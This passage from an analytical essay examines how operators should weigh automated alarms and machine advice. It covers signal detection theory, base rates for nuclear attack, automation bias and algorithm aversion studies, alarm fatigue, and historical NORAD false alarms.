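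Signal detection theory describes any detector by its sensitivity, meaning how well it separates real events from background noise, and its criterion, which for a machine is its alarm threshold. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, treat the alarm and its user as two detectors, each with some evidence about the same event. The alarm's evidence and the user's must be imperfectly correlated, because otherwise one of them would be redundant. The user's best criterion is a likelihood ratio equal to the odds against the event multiplied by *L_F*/*L_M*, where *L_F* is the loss from a false alarm and *L_M* is the loss from a miss. When the alarm sounds, the odds against the event fall, so the user should require less further evidence before responding.

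By this rough measure, with the losses above, launching on a calm-day alarm would require the operator to have additional evidence about 1,000 times as likely in a real attack as in a false alarm. In the crisis, evidence about ten times as likely would be enough.

Petrov had knowledge that the warning system lacked, from his work on its software and his training in what an American attack would look like. Once engineers build such knowledge into a system, it no longer gives the operator a further reason to doubt an alarm. If the computer already lowered its confidence whenever it detected only a few missiles, an operator who discounted the alarm for the same reason would count the evidence twice and dismiss too many real attacks.

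Some operators should follow an alarm even when they have independent evidence about whether it is correct. In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) studied a cheese factory in Israel where sensors alert the control room when a milk tank is empty. The operator then presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. Each tank empties nearly five times a day, and across all 30 tanks a sensor reports a full tank as empty only about once a month, so an alert is correct 99.975% of the time. Operators can also remember when they last filled a tank, but they estimate that this memory is only 90% reliable.

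Flushing a full tank costs about 5,040 shekels in ruined milk and detergent, while climbing up to check an empty one costs about 750 in lost production. With these costs, the formula gives a threshold of 87%, meaning the operator should flush without checking if the alert is more than 87% likely to be correct. Even when he believes the tank is full, the alert is still 99.8% likely to be correct, so he should flush it. His memory would have to be right about 99.8% of the time to justify climbing up to check.

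Douer and colleagues measure this with a ratio from information theory, the entropy (uncertainty) of the operator's actions given the machine's output, divided by the entropy of his actions overall. The ratio is 1 if his actions are independent of the machine and 0 if the machine's output determines them. It is 0 for the dairy operator who acts optimally. Douer and Meyer conclude more generally that putting a human in the loop does not ensure that the human contributes anything.

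Real missile attacks are so rare that even a good alarm leaves a missile-warning officer very uncertain, and a moderately strong observation, such as the size of the salvo, can move the probability of a real attack from 49% to 6%. The officer's judgement can therefore help far more than the dairy operator's, but he has much less chance to learn whether it is good. The dairy staff discover a mistake within five minutes, when the production line starts to release green milk products.

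Sorkin and Woods (1985) show in *Systems with Human Monitors* that when a person checks a machine's alarms, the alarm threshold that gives the machine the best balance of detections and false alarms is not the best one for the machine and the person together. Designers usually choose that threshold. The paper models the machine and the person as partly correlated noisy channels, with the person checking the process only after the machine has raised an alert.

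An invented example shows why. The machine from before detects 95% of attacks and gives one false alarm per 1,000 days. An officer is added who confirms 98% of real alarms and dismisses 95% of false ones. The pair reports a false attack only once in 20,000 days, but it detects just 93% of real ones, because the machine and the officer must both recognise an attack. A second check of this kind can only remove alarms, so the designer makes the machine more sensitive. It now detects 99% of attacks but gives one false alarm every 100 days. If the officer performs as before, the pair detects 97% of attacks and reports a false one every 2,000 days. It therefore detects more attacks and reports fewer false ones than the original machine did alone.

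Everything depends on that "if". The officer now faces ten times as many false alarms, and the extra ones may be harder to tell from attacks. Sorkin and Woods found that overall performance is highly sensitive to how the person's monitoring strategy interacts with the machine's setting, and they recommend choosing the setting with the operator's workload in mind. (How real operators react to frequent false alarms is a matter for experiment.)

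A new system is harder to judge because nobody yet knows how good it is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, prove that a person who knows a machine's accuracy, and how its errors relate to their own, can benefit from any information in its output that they lack. If the person knows only that the machine has some minimum accuracy, they are still guaranteed to benefit as long as their errors and the machine's are not positively correlated. If the errors are positively correlated, the benefit is guaranteed only if the machine is more accurate, or the person less accurate, in proportion to the correlation.

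Byun and Wilder's proofs concern forecasts made with AI, but the reasoning applies to an officer with a year-old satellite system. His safest contribution is evidence that fails for different reasons than the satellites do. By that test, Petrov's ideas about American strategy were more valuable than the picture from the satellites' own telescopes. In Byun and Wilder's data, from forecasting and social science, human and machine errors were positively correlated, so independence can't be assumed. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), people's results improved more with AI models that offered more of the information they lacked, as the theory predicts.

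### A base rate nobody has measured

Engineers can count false alarms and estimate the detection rate from ordinary missile tests, but the Bayes calculation also needs the prior probability of an attack. They cannot estimate that from past nuclear missile attacks, because there have been none. *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* notes that the need to assume a prior probability has long made the method controversial even for ordinary radar, where real targets do appear.

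Estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war are rough. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer, estimates it only to an order of magnitude and considers 10% a year almost surely too high. *What Are the Odds* (2018) applies Bayesian reasoning to three routes to nuclear war and finds the combined probability "quite high". Both estimates include wars that grow out of a conventional battle or a false alarm, and the risk of those wars gives an operator little help in judging whether missiles have just been launched in a surprise attack. *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, judges that the risk of a surprise attack on the United States is probably not significant, given the variety of American forces an attacker would have to destroy.

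How much this ignorance matters depends on the response. If the calm-day base rate were ten times higher, the alarm would be real about 9% of the time, and if it were ten times lower, about 0.1%. The threshold for evacuation falls inside that range and the one for a report falls at its edge, so the guess about the base rate can decide whether either response is justified. The decision to launch is less sensitive to the base rate. With the invented detection rate and losses, the alarm alone would justify launching only if the probability of an attack that day was already about 1% before it sounded. Even at Hellman's upper limit of 10% a year, and assuming every war began with a surprise missile attack, the calm-day alarm would be real only about one time in five. A leader therefore doesn't need an accurate base rate to know that a single alarm on an ordinary day doesn't justify launching.

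*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, an analysis of the American warning system, argues that the probabilities themselves may be "fuzzy" because the evidence is thin, and asks how much weight that fuzziness should have when the danger is an accidental nuclear attack. One cautious answer is to calculate the result for the highest and lowest believable base rates, and to take an irreversible step only if both results support it.

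A crisis makes such caution harder. It justifies a higher base rate, which alone raised the probability that the alarm was real from 0.9% to 49% in the example. But it also makes leaders feel that they have less time and makes them more afraid of waiting. It may also increase the number of false alarms, if forces hold more exercises or operators make their sensors more sensitive. If false alarms tripled in the example, the probability during a crisis would fall from 49% to 24%. An officer who accounts for the greater danger but not the extra false alarms will be too ready to believe an alarm.

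Warning rules can build in the same mistake. Barrett and colleagues assume in their model that the United States and Russia would want signs of attack from both satellites and radar when tension is low, but would consider launching on one kind of sensor in a crisis. They acknowledge that the real policies are uncertain. They build on *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis by Marsh, an American naval officer, who found accidental war significantly more likely under a policy of launch on warning. In Barrett and colleagues' terms, that policy means acting on one kind of sensor. Suppose, continuing with the invented numbers, that radar detects 90% of attacks and would wrongly confirm only one in 1,000 false satellite alarms. An alarm from both sensors on a calm day would then mean a 90% chance of attack, compared with 49% for an alarm from one sensor in a crisis, so the crisis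 rule would let leaders act on much weaker grounds.

Bruce Blair described a related fault at NORAD. In his account, NORAD in effect gave strategic intelligence, the general assessment of whether an enemy was likely to attack, the same weight as satellites or radars, and positive signs from any two of the three justified high confidence that an attack was under way. Tension plus one faulty satellite reading would have been enough to produce that confidence. By the calculation above, a satellite warning during a period of tension means about an even chance that the attack is real.

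### An enemy who knows the rule

The small-salvo argument depends on only 5% of real attacks looking small. But an enemy, unlike a cloud or a computer chip, can learn that operators dismiss small salvos, and would then have a reason to make an attack look small. If 40% of real attacks looked small, the probability that a small-salvo alarm in a crisis was real would rise from 6% to 32%. At 80%, real attacks and false alarms would be equally likely to look small, so the operator could learn nothing from the number of missiles and the probability would be back at 49%.

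The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, which Blum and Paté-Cornell reconstruct, is a case of an enemy controlling the evidence. The last radio signals that American listeners attributed to Japan's aircraft carriers came on 26 November 1941, and the listeners placed the ships near their home bases. The carriers kept radio silence from the next morning. Analysts in Hawaii and the Philippines then reported no sign that the fleet had left home waters, which readers could easily take to mean that it had not.

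In the Bayesian model, the silence was informative because it was more likely if the carriers were heading for Hawaii than if they were in the Japanese-held islands of the central Pacific. An American study in March 1941 had warned that a fast raiding force might reach Hawaii without any warning from intelligence, whereas American analysts expected heavy radio traffic from ships in the islands. Blum and Paté-Cornell took their likelihoods from documents of the time, but they knew the outcome when they chose which documents mattered. The meaning of the silence would have been harder to see in November 1941. Still, the case shows that an operator should consider what a missing signal would mean if someone were suppressing it deliberately.

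Small salvos are less useful to an attacker than radio silence. They make sense mainly for a strike on leaders or communications, and then only if operators' disbelief delays the response until it is too late. The attacker also gains little if the operator applies the right threshold to each response. Nobody with a launch threshold of 91% would launch at either 6% or 49%, so discounting the salvo doesn't change that decision, and 6% is already enough for a report and an evacuation. An attacker has much less to gain from an operator who promptly reports small alarms as probably false than from one who dismisses them.

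## How people respond to alarms and machine advice

People often give an alarm more or less weight than Bayes' rule would, given the alarm's accuracy. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and it might lead an officer to confirm a false alarm. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more likely to be right than one's own judgement, and an officer with this tendency might dismiss a warning of a real attack.

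Automation bias produces two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they follow a machine's wrong advice, and an error of omission when they overlook something because the machine did not flag it. An officer who failed to notice missiles on radar because the satellites had raised no alarm would be making an error of omission.

### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-making?* (1999). It was the first study to compare the same cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map,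 and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone.

Half of the participants had a computer aid that signalled when to respond. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid gave no signal for six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
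|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent when it should have spoken up | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, while the others missed only 3% of the same events. They also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. (The students without the aid never saw those instructions, so nothing misled them.)

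Overall, the aid did more good than harm, which makes automation bias hard to notice in everyday work. It did harm only in the 12 events where it failed, which were also the only events where a person had to correct it. The aided students got fewer than half of those events right.

Participants underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% on average when it was really 94%. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

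Professional pilots made the same mistake as the students, who were earning course credit and may not have cared much about a simulated gauge. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning display falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire. Almost all of them shut down the engine anyway, then said on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to justify it. In a study of airline-style cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots explaining their decisions were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. A warning officer who did this could sincerely tell his superiors that other evidence had confirmed the alarm.

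Wrong machine advice can mislead even experienced doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

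*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. One group received correct suggestions, and the other received serious errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of each group used the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The group with correct suggestions scored 85% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with errors scored 73%.

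The trial had no group that worked without AI, so part of that gap reflects the loss of good advice in three cases. An earlier simulation compared how 223 health professionals performed with and without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

### Rejecting advice that is right

Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues introduced the term algorithm aversion in 2015. They found that people penalise an algorithm for mistakes they would forgive in a person, as summarised in *Human aversion?* (2025). People often reject the algorithm even when they know that it is more accurate and that ignoring it will cost them money. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) notes that the aversion is often stronger among experts. A missile-warning officer is an expert who regularly sees the system make mistakes, so he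 seems likely to share this aversion.

*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* also describes the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in which people follow the same advice more readily if they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. The evidence on when each tendency prevails is confusing. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 evaluations of AI systems and found conflicting results on whether experts show automation bias at all. They write that overloaded users either accept the machine's advice to save effort or stop using the machine, and that researchers don't yet understand why people differ. An officer with three minutes to assess a missile warning is certainly overloaded, so this finding doesn't predict which way he will err.

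### Cadets and the public identify aircraft

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, set out to measure both failures in future army officers. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to take a survey, and 236 volunteered. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or younger and with some university education.

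Survey participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice that they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They were told that some advisers had been extensively tested and others were still in testing. Whether the advice was right was set at random.

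In the five harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden, so participants couldn't check the advice against the picture. Kahn and colleagues therefore measured the two failures only in the five easier rounds, and only in those with AI advice. They counted switching to a wrong answer on the AI's advice as automation bias, and not switching when the AI was right as algorithm aversion.

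| Result in the easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

These percentages are shares of all the rounds analysed, including those with correct advice. Kahn and colleagues estimate that, when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. By either measure, the cadets made this error less than half as often as the public.

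The figures for rejecting correct advice are much less informative. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in 44% of them. That makes about 519 rounds with AI advice, almost the same as the 516 in the analysis, so the analysis probably includes rounds in which the AI and the cadet agreed. A cadet who answered correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

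This would explain an otherwise strange result. If the AI was right in about half of the 516 rounds, the cadets "rejected" nearly nine in ten of its correct recommendations. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. This makes it unsafe to conclude, as they do, that people reject good advice far more often than they follow bad advice.

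The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often is better supported, but its cause is unclear. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, little better than guessing between two options. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, but the difference in following wrong advice remained after adjustment for practice scores. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may account for it, though they accept that they cannot prove this.

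The two groups also answered three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison still works because the task requires no technical knowledge and the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The second claim is doubtful because at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). If the public had taken the survey in 2025, they might have been more trusting of the AI or more wary of it. The groups differed in other ways too. For example, 72% of the cadets were male, compared with 43% of the public.

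Even without these problems, a 12-minute survey would be weak evidence about how an officer would treat a real alert. Wrong answers had no consequences, whereas real danger might make an officer check the evidence more carefully or trust the computer more readily. Participants also formed their own judgement before they saw any advice, but a warning officer hears the alarm first and must then decide whether to doubt it. The survey did not measure errors of omission either, because people who received no advice could not revise their answers.

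The public sample came from a larger experiment by two of the same researchers. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave the task to 9,000 adults in nine countries and scored their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most.

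Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are overconfident. In their view, beginners distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know more judge it better. But the result includes changes of answer that followed correct advice, so a low rate of changing answers could mean good judgement or too much distrust. Few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. In the later comparison with cadets, a person's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice.

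### The cry-wolf effect

Participants in these surveys received each piece of advice only once, whereas a warning officer may hear false alarms from the same system for years. When most alarms are false, operators trust them less and respond more slowly or less often, according to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. Psychologists call this the "cry wolf" effect. Some of it is sensible, because an operator should expect the next alarm to be false if nearly all the previous ones were, but it becomes dangerous when the operator stops checking.

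Researchers distinguish two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance is responding when it sounds, and reliance is relaxing while it is silent. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, because an alarm that often sounds for no reason may still catch every real event. If it does, people can fully trust its silence.

People don't keep compliance and reliance entirely separate. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) asked 32 students to track a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. One group had an alarm that caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. Another group's alarm gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The remaining students had either a perfect alarm or none.

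The students with the false alarms were worse at telling failures from normal readings than those with no alarm. They also tracked the target worse than the students with a perfect alarm, even while their alarm was silent. They were apparently still checking the gauge, although their alarm never missed a failure and the researchers had told them which kind of error to expect. The frequent misses in the other group mainly affected reliance. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms did more damage overall.

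*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) tested a warning system that both raised false alarms and missed threats. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids after seeing a red signal for "threat" or a green one for "no threat". Students relied on the green signals when 95% of the red ones were correct, but not when only 75% were, even though 90% of the green signals were correct in both conditions. Making the green signals less accurate, however, did not change how students responded to the red ones.

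In every condition, the students would have done better by simply obeying the signal. Wiczorek and colleagues concluded that involving a person did not improve the result, mainly because the students gave the signal too little weight. The theory of alarms predicts this loss when a person overrules a more accurate detector.

A missile-warning system's alarms may be correct far less than 75% of the time. In the invented example of a calm day, fewer than 1% were real. If officers behaved like the students, they would take little reassurance from the system's silence and would keep watching the raw sensor data. That could be useful if they had nothing else to do, but harmful if it distracted them from other work. The comparison is rough because half of the students' trials contained a real target, while no missile-warning officer has ever seen a real nuclear attack.

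Experiments on drivers give mixed results. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that participants ignored warning sounds whether the sounds were more or less reliable. It also cites simulator studies in which compliance stayed about the same across different false alarm rates. In one study, drivers who had learned to ignore an unreliable warning were less affected when it missed a real hazard.

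Hospitals provide the best evidence from daily work. The American Association of Critical-Care Nurses defines alarm fatigue as sensory overload from excessive alarms, which leaves clinicians less sensitive to alarms and more likely to miss one. *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality* cites reports that staff may hear up to 1,000 alarms in a shift. According to *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, earlier observational studies classed 72% to 99% of intensive care alarms as clinically irrelevant or requiring no action, and more recent reviews put the figure as high as 94%.

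Many of these alarms are accurate but need no response, as when a monitor detects a brief, harmless change in heart rate, so they are not false in the sense that matters for missile warning. They still affect staff in much the same way as false alarms. *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* links alarm fatigue to slow responses to genuine, life-threatening alarms, and in some cases to no response. Nurses also have many other demands on their attention, so the number of alarms may do as much harm as the share that are false. Missile-warning officers hear far fewer alarms, and a call to a conference interrupts everything else, so they are more likely to become too confident that an alarm is false than to fail to hear it.

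### What automation leaves to the operator

Most of these experiments tested people who had just learned a task or a machine. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge considered the effects over a whole career in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay mainly about industrial control rooms. She argued that designers automate work because they consider people unreliable, but leave the operator the tasks they could not automate. The operator must watch the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

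Even a motivated person cannot concentrate on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An automatic alarm can do the watching instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Operators also can't easily check a computer that uses more information and decides faster than they do, so they can only judge whether its answer looks reasonable.

Taking over from an automated system is hard because skills fade without use, and people recall knowledge quickly only if they use it often. Operators take control when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than routine work requires. Bainbridge pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant could usually draw on their experience of running it by hand, but their successors would not have that experience.

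Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely step in. Simulators help, but they can't reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so operators need general strategies as well as set responses. She found it ironic that employers train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence.

In 1983, Petrov could draw on his experience of working on the warning software. An officer who had only watched the screen would have had much less reason to doubt a warning that the computer rated as highly reliable.

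Bainbridge's essay is an argument, not an experiment, but later findings support part of it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. People have little reason to check a machine that rarely fails. As medical AI improves, doctors may therefore see fewer wrong suggestions but accept a larger share of them.

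Reducing false alarms, the obvious cure for the cry-wolf effect, would give operators more reason to take each alarm seriously but less practice at recognising false ones. The 147 American conferences in 1979 and early 1980 at least kept officers used to questioning what their screens showed, but gave them no practice at recognising a real attack, the hard case that nobody in missile warning has ever handled.

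### What reduces each failure

Telling people to check the machine is not enough. In a second simulator experiment, Skitka gave some students the usual training, told others that they must verify all of the aid's output, and taught a third group about automation bias and how to avoid it. The aid gave six wrong instructions. Students with the usual training followed an average of 3.8 of them and those told to verify followed 3.3, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those taught about the bias followed 2.6, significantly fewer than either of the other groups.

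Even after this training, students followed more than two in five wrong instructions, and the training did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction did not affect either error. Adding a second crew member made no difference either, although both people were responsible for monitoring. This is a reason not to assume that two officers at one console will catch twice as many mistakes.

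A sense of responsibility may help. In Mosier and colleagues' cockpit study, pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, but the researchers' attempt to make pilots feel accountable had no significant effect. Careful pilots may simply be the ones who feel accountable, in which case an employer's threat to hold people to account would not produce the same result.

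Explanations from the machine do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Better information about when to doubt the machine seems more useful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 doctors trained in AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, which was seriously wrong in three. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the doctors who saw only the recommendations, although the plausible range was 1.4 to 13.9.

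The trial describes these cues as a nudge, but the rating for each case also gave the doctors new evidence, because it averaged the assessments of three AI models from different families. The doctors may have improved because they had a second opinion rather than because they were more vigilant. This is a reason for a warning system to show an officer what an independent sensor detects rather than remind him to be sceptical.

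Algorithm aversion calls for different measures. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) describes research in which people became more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it, even slightly. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a study in which training nurses to manage alarms, including setting them for individual patients, reduced false alarms and alarm fatigue. A nuclear warning system could hardly let each officer choose his own threshold, since the same reading might then cause an alarm on one shift and not on the next. But officers who can report how confident they are have some influence over the response without altering the machine.

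Training against automation bias could make algorithm aversion worse, depending on what people learn. If a course only makes officers more suspicious, they will reject more false alarms but also more real ones. In signal detection terms, the course has changed their criterion but not their sensitivity. If the course teaches them to recognise the signs of a particular fault, they can reject more false alarms without rejecting more real ones.

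There is some evidence that people can improve in this second way. West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, while the matched public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. In the 2026 trial, half of ChatGPT's recommendations were right, so the doctors' higher overall scores mean that they gained more from catching bad advice than they lost from any doubts about good advice. Neither study followed people long enough to show whether the improvement lasts.

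Every alarm of a nuclear attack so far has been false, so a missile-warning officer who dismissed them all would have a perfect record. Training therefore has to include both convincing simulated attacks and false alarms, and instructors have to score the two separately so that nobody can do well by always giving the same answer. The simulated attacks must also stay off the live warning computers, where exercise data ended up in 1979.

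## Other cases in which operators overrode or obeyed an alarm

In a simulated attack, the instructor knows the right answer and can score an officer against it. After a real alarm, investigators have to determine whether the warning was correct and whether the people who received it obeyed it. The cases in this table cover all four combinations. Überlingen accounts for two of them, because both crews received correct warnings, and one obeyed while the other did the opposite.

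| Case | Was the warning right? | What people did | Time available or taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American missile warning, November 1979 | No | Took precautions, then dismissed it | Under 6 minutes, by the official account | Fighters and a command aircraft took off |
| American missile warning, 3 June 1980 | No | Took precautions, then dismissed it | Doubts within minutes, 33 minutes to stand down | Bomber crews started their engines |
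| Norwegian research rocket, 1995 | Right about a rocket, wrong about a threat | Passed the alert up, then cancelled it | Minutes | No launch |
| Patriot battery in the Iraq war, 2003 | No | Obeyed it and fired | About 1 minute | 2 dead |
| Überlingen air collision, 2002 | Yes | One crew obeyed, the other did the opposite | About 36 seconds | 71 dead |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | The ship's data were right, but the crew misread them | Fired | Under 4 minutes | 290 dead |

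### American alarms that officers caught

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a mass Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live screens, and the computers sent it on to the other command posts. The main official account is a memo from Secretary of Defense Harold Brown to President Carter, forwarded by White House military aide William Odom in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was false. The Office of Technology Assessment later warned about this kind of structured human error.

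Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that something was wrong. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles on their way from submarines, but the radars and satellites were working normally and had detected none. By Brown's account, a threat assessment conference concluded in less than six minutes that the alarm was false. Ten fighters had taken off in the meantime, and so had the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

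The officers recognised the alarm as false through independent confirmation, meaning a second source of evidence that does not share the first one's causes of error. The test data had entered NORAD's computers, but the sensors also sent their readings to the other posts by separate routes. The officers could therefore check the alarm without guessing at Soviet intentions or relying on one person's judgement.

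Some details remain in dispute. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had gone on alert. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that missile crews went to a higher state of alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had the records, but his memo also lists reassuring points to make to Congress and the allies. According to the headline of a later National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles. This is harder to reconcile with Brown's account, because it would mean that the centre responsible for assessing the alarm believed it for longer than he admitted.

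Nobody found out exactly what had happened. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after months of tests that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Brown had assured Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer made a repeat impossible. Four months later, test data was mistaken for real data twice in two days, once when a radar's computer processed a simulated target as real and once when an operator in Australia set a switch wrongly. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), staff recognised both errors quickly. A general was monitoring each test, and everybody involved had received 72 hours' notice of the second.

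The faulty chip behind the June 1980 false alarms showed an early sign of trouble on 28 May, when Strategic Air Command's screen displayed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the Pentagon's alternate command post displayed 9,000. Nobody called a conference. The alarm of 3 June lasted much longer. Podvig pieced together this sequence in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), using declassified documents that do not fully agree.

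| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200 |
| 2 | Its duty controller sends bomber and tanker crews to start their engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 6 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
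| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| 24 | He raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 29 | NORAD formally reports "no" threat |
| 32–33 | The conference ends, then the bomber alert |

In his memo to Carter on these alarms, *False Missile Alert* (Department of Defense, 1980), Brown points out that sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so duty officers knew from the beginning that the alarm was probably false. Yet they needed half an hour to end it. The Pentagon's duty officer even called the higher-level conference after all the command posts had decided that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater explain that he wanted to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig considers this explanation too generous. The higher-level conference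 had its own checklist, and following it put the Pacific aircraft in the air.

Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration and reproduced the fault. Strategic Air Command started its bombers' engines again. NORAD formally reported no threat within four minutes, but the bomber alert lasted 17. Hart and Goldwater defend the engine starts as prudent, since bombers have very little time to escape and starting an engine commits nobody to an attack. A low threshold is reasonable for such a minor, reversible step, but the defence is weaker for the second alert, because the command already knew that the equipment was producing false warnings. Starting the engines also carried some risk. Journalists at the time asked whether Soviet officers might see the American alert and respond with one of their own, and a Pentagon official could say only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were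 as good as American ones.

Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people evaluated the bad data correctly and prevented any irrevocable action. Podvig concluded that "having a human in the loop does not really guarantee anything". He was struck by how much weight officers gave to random numbers on one screen when the satellites and radars showed nothing, and he suggests that a checklist should let them report that they don't trust the machine. The senators are right about the outcome, but Podvig's criticism matters in harder cases, where the suspect screen is the only evidence or nobody at NORAD can explain how the computer produced the data on it.

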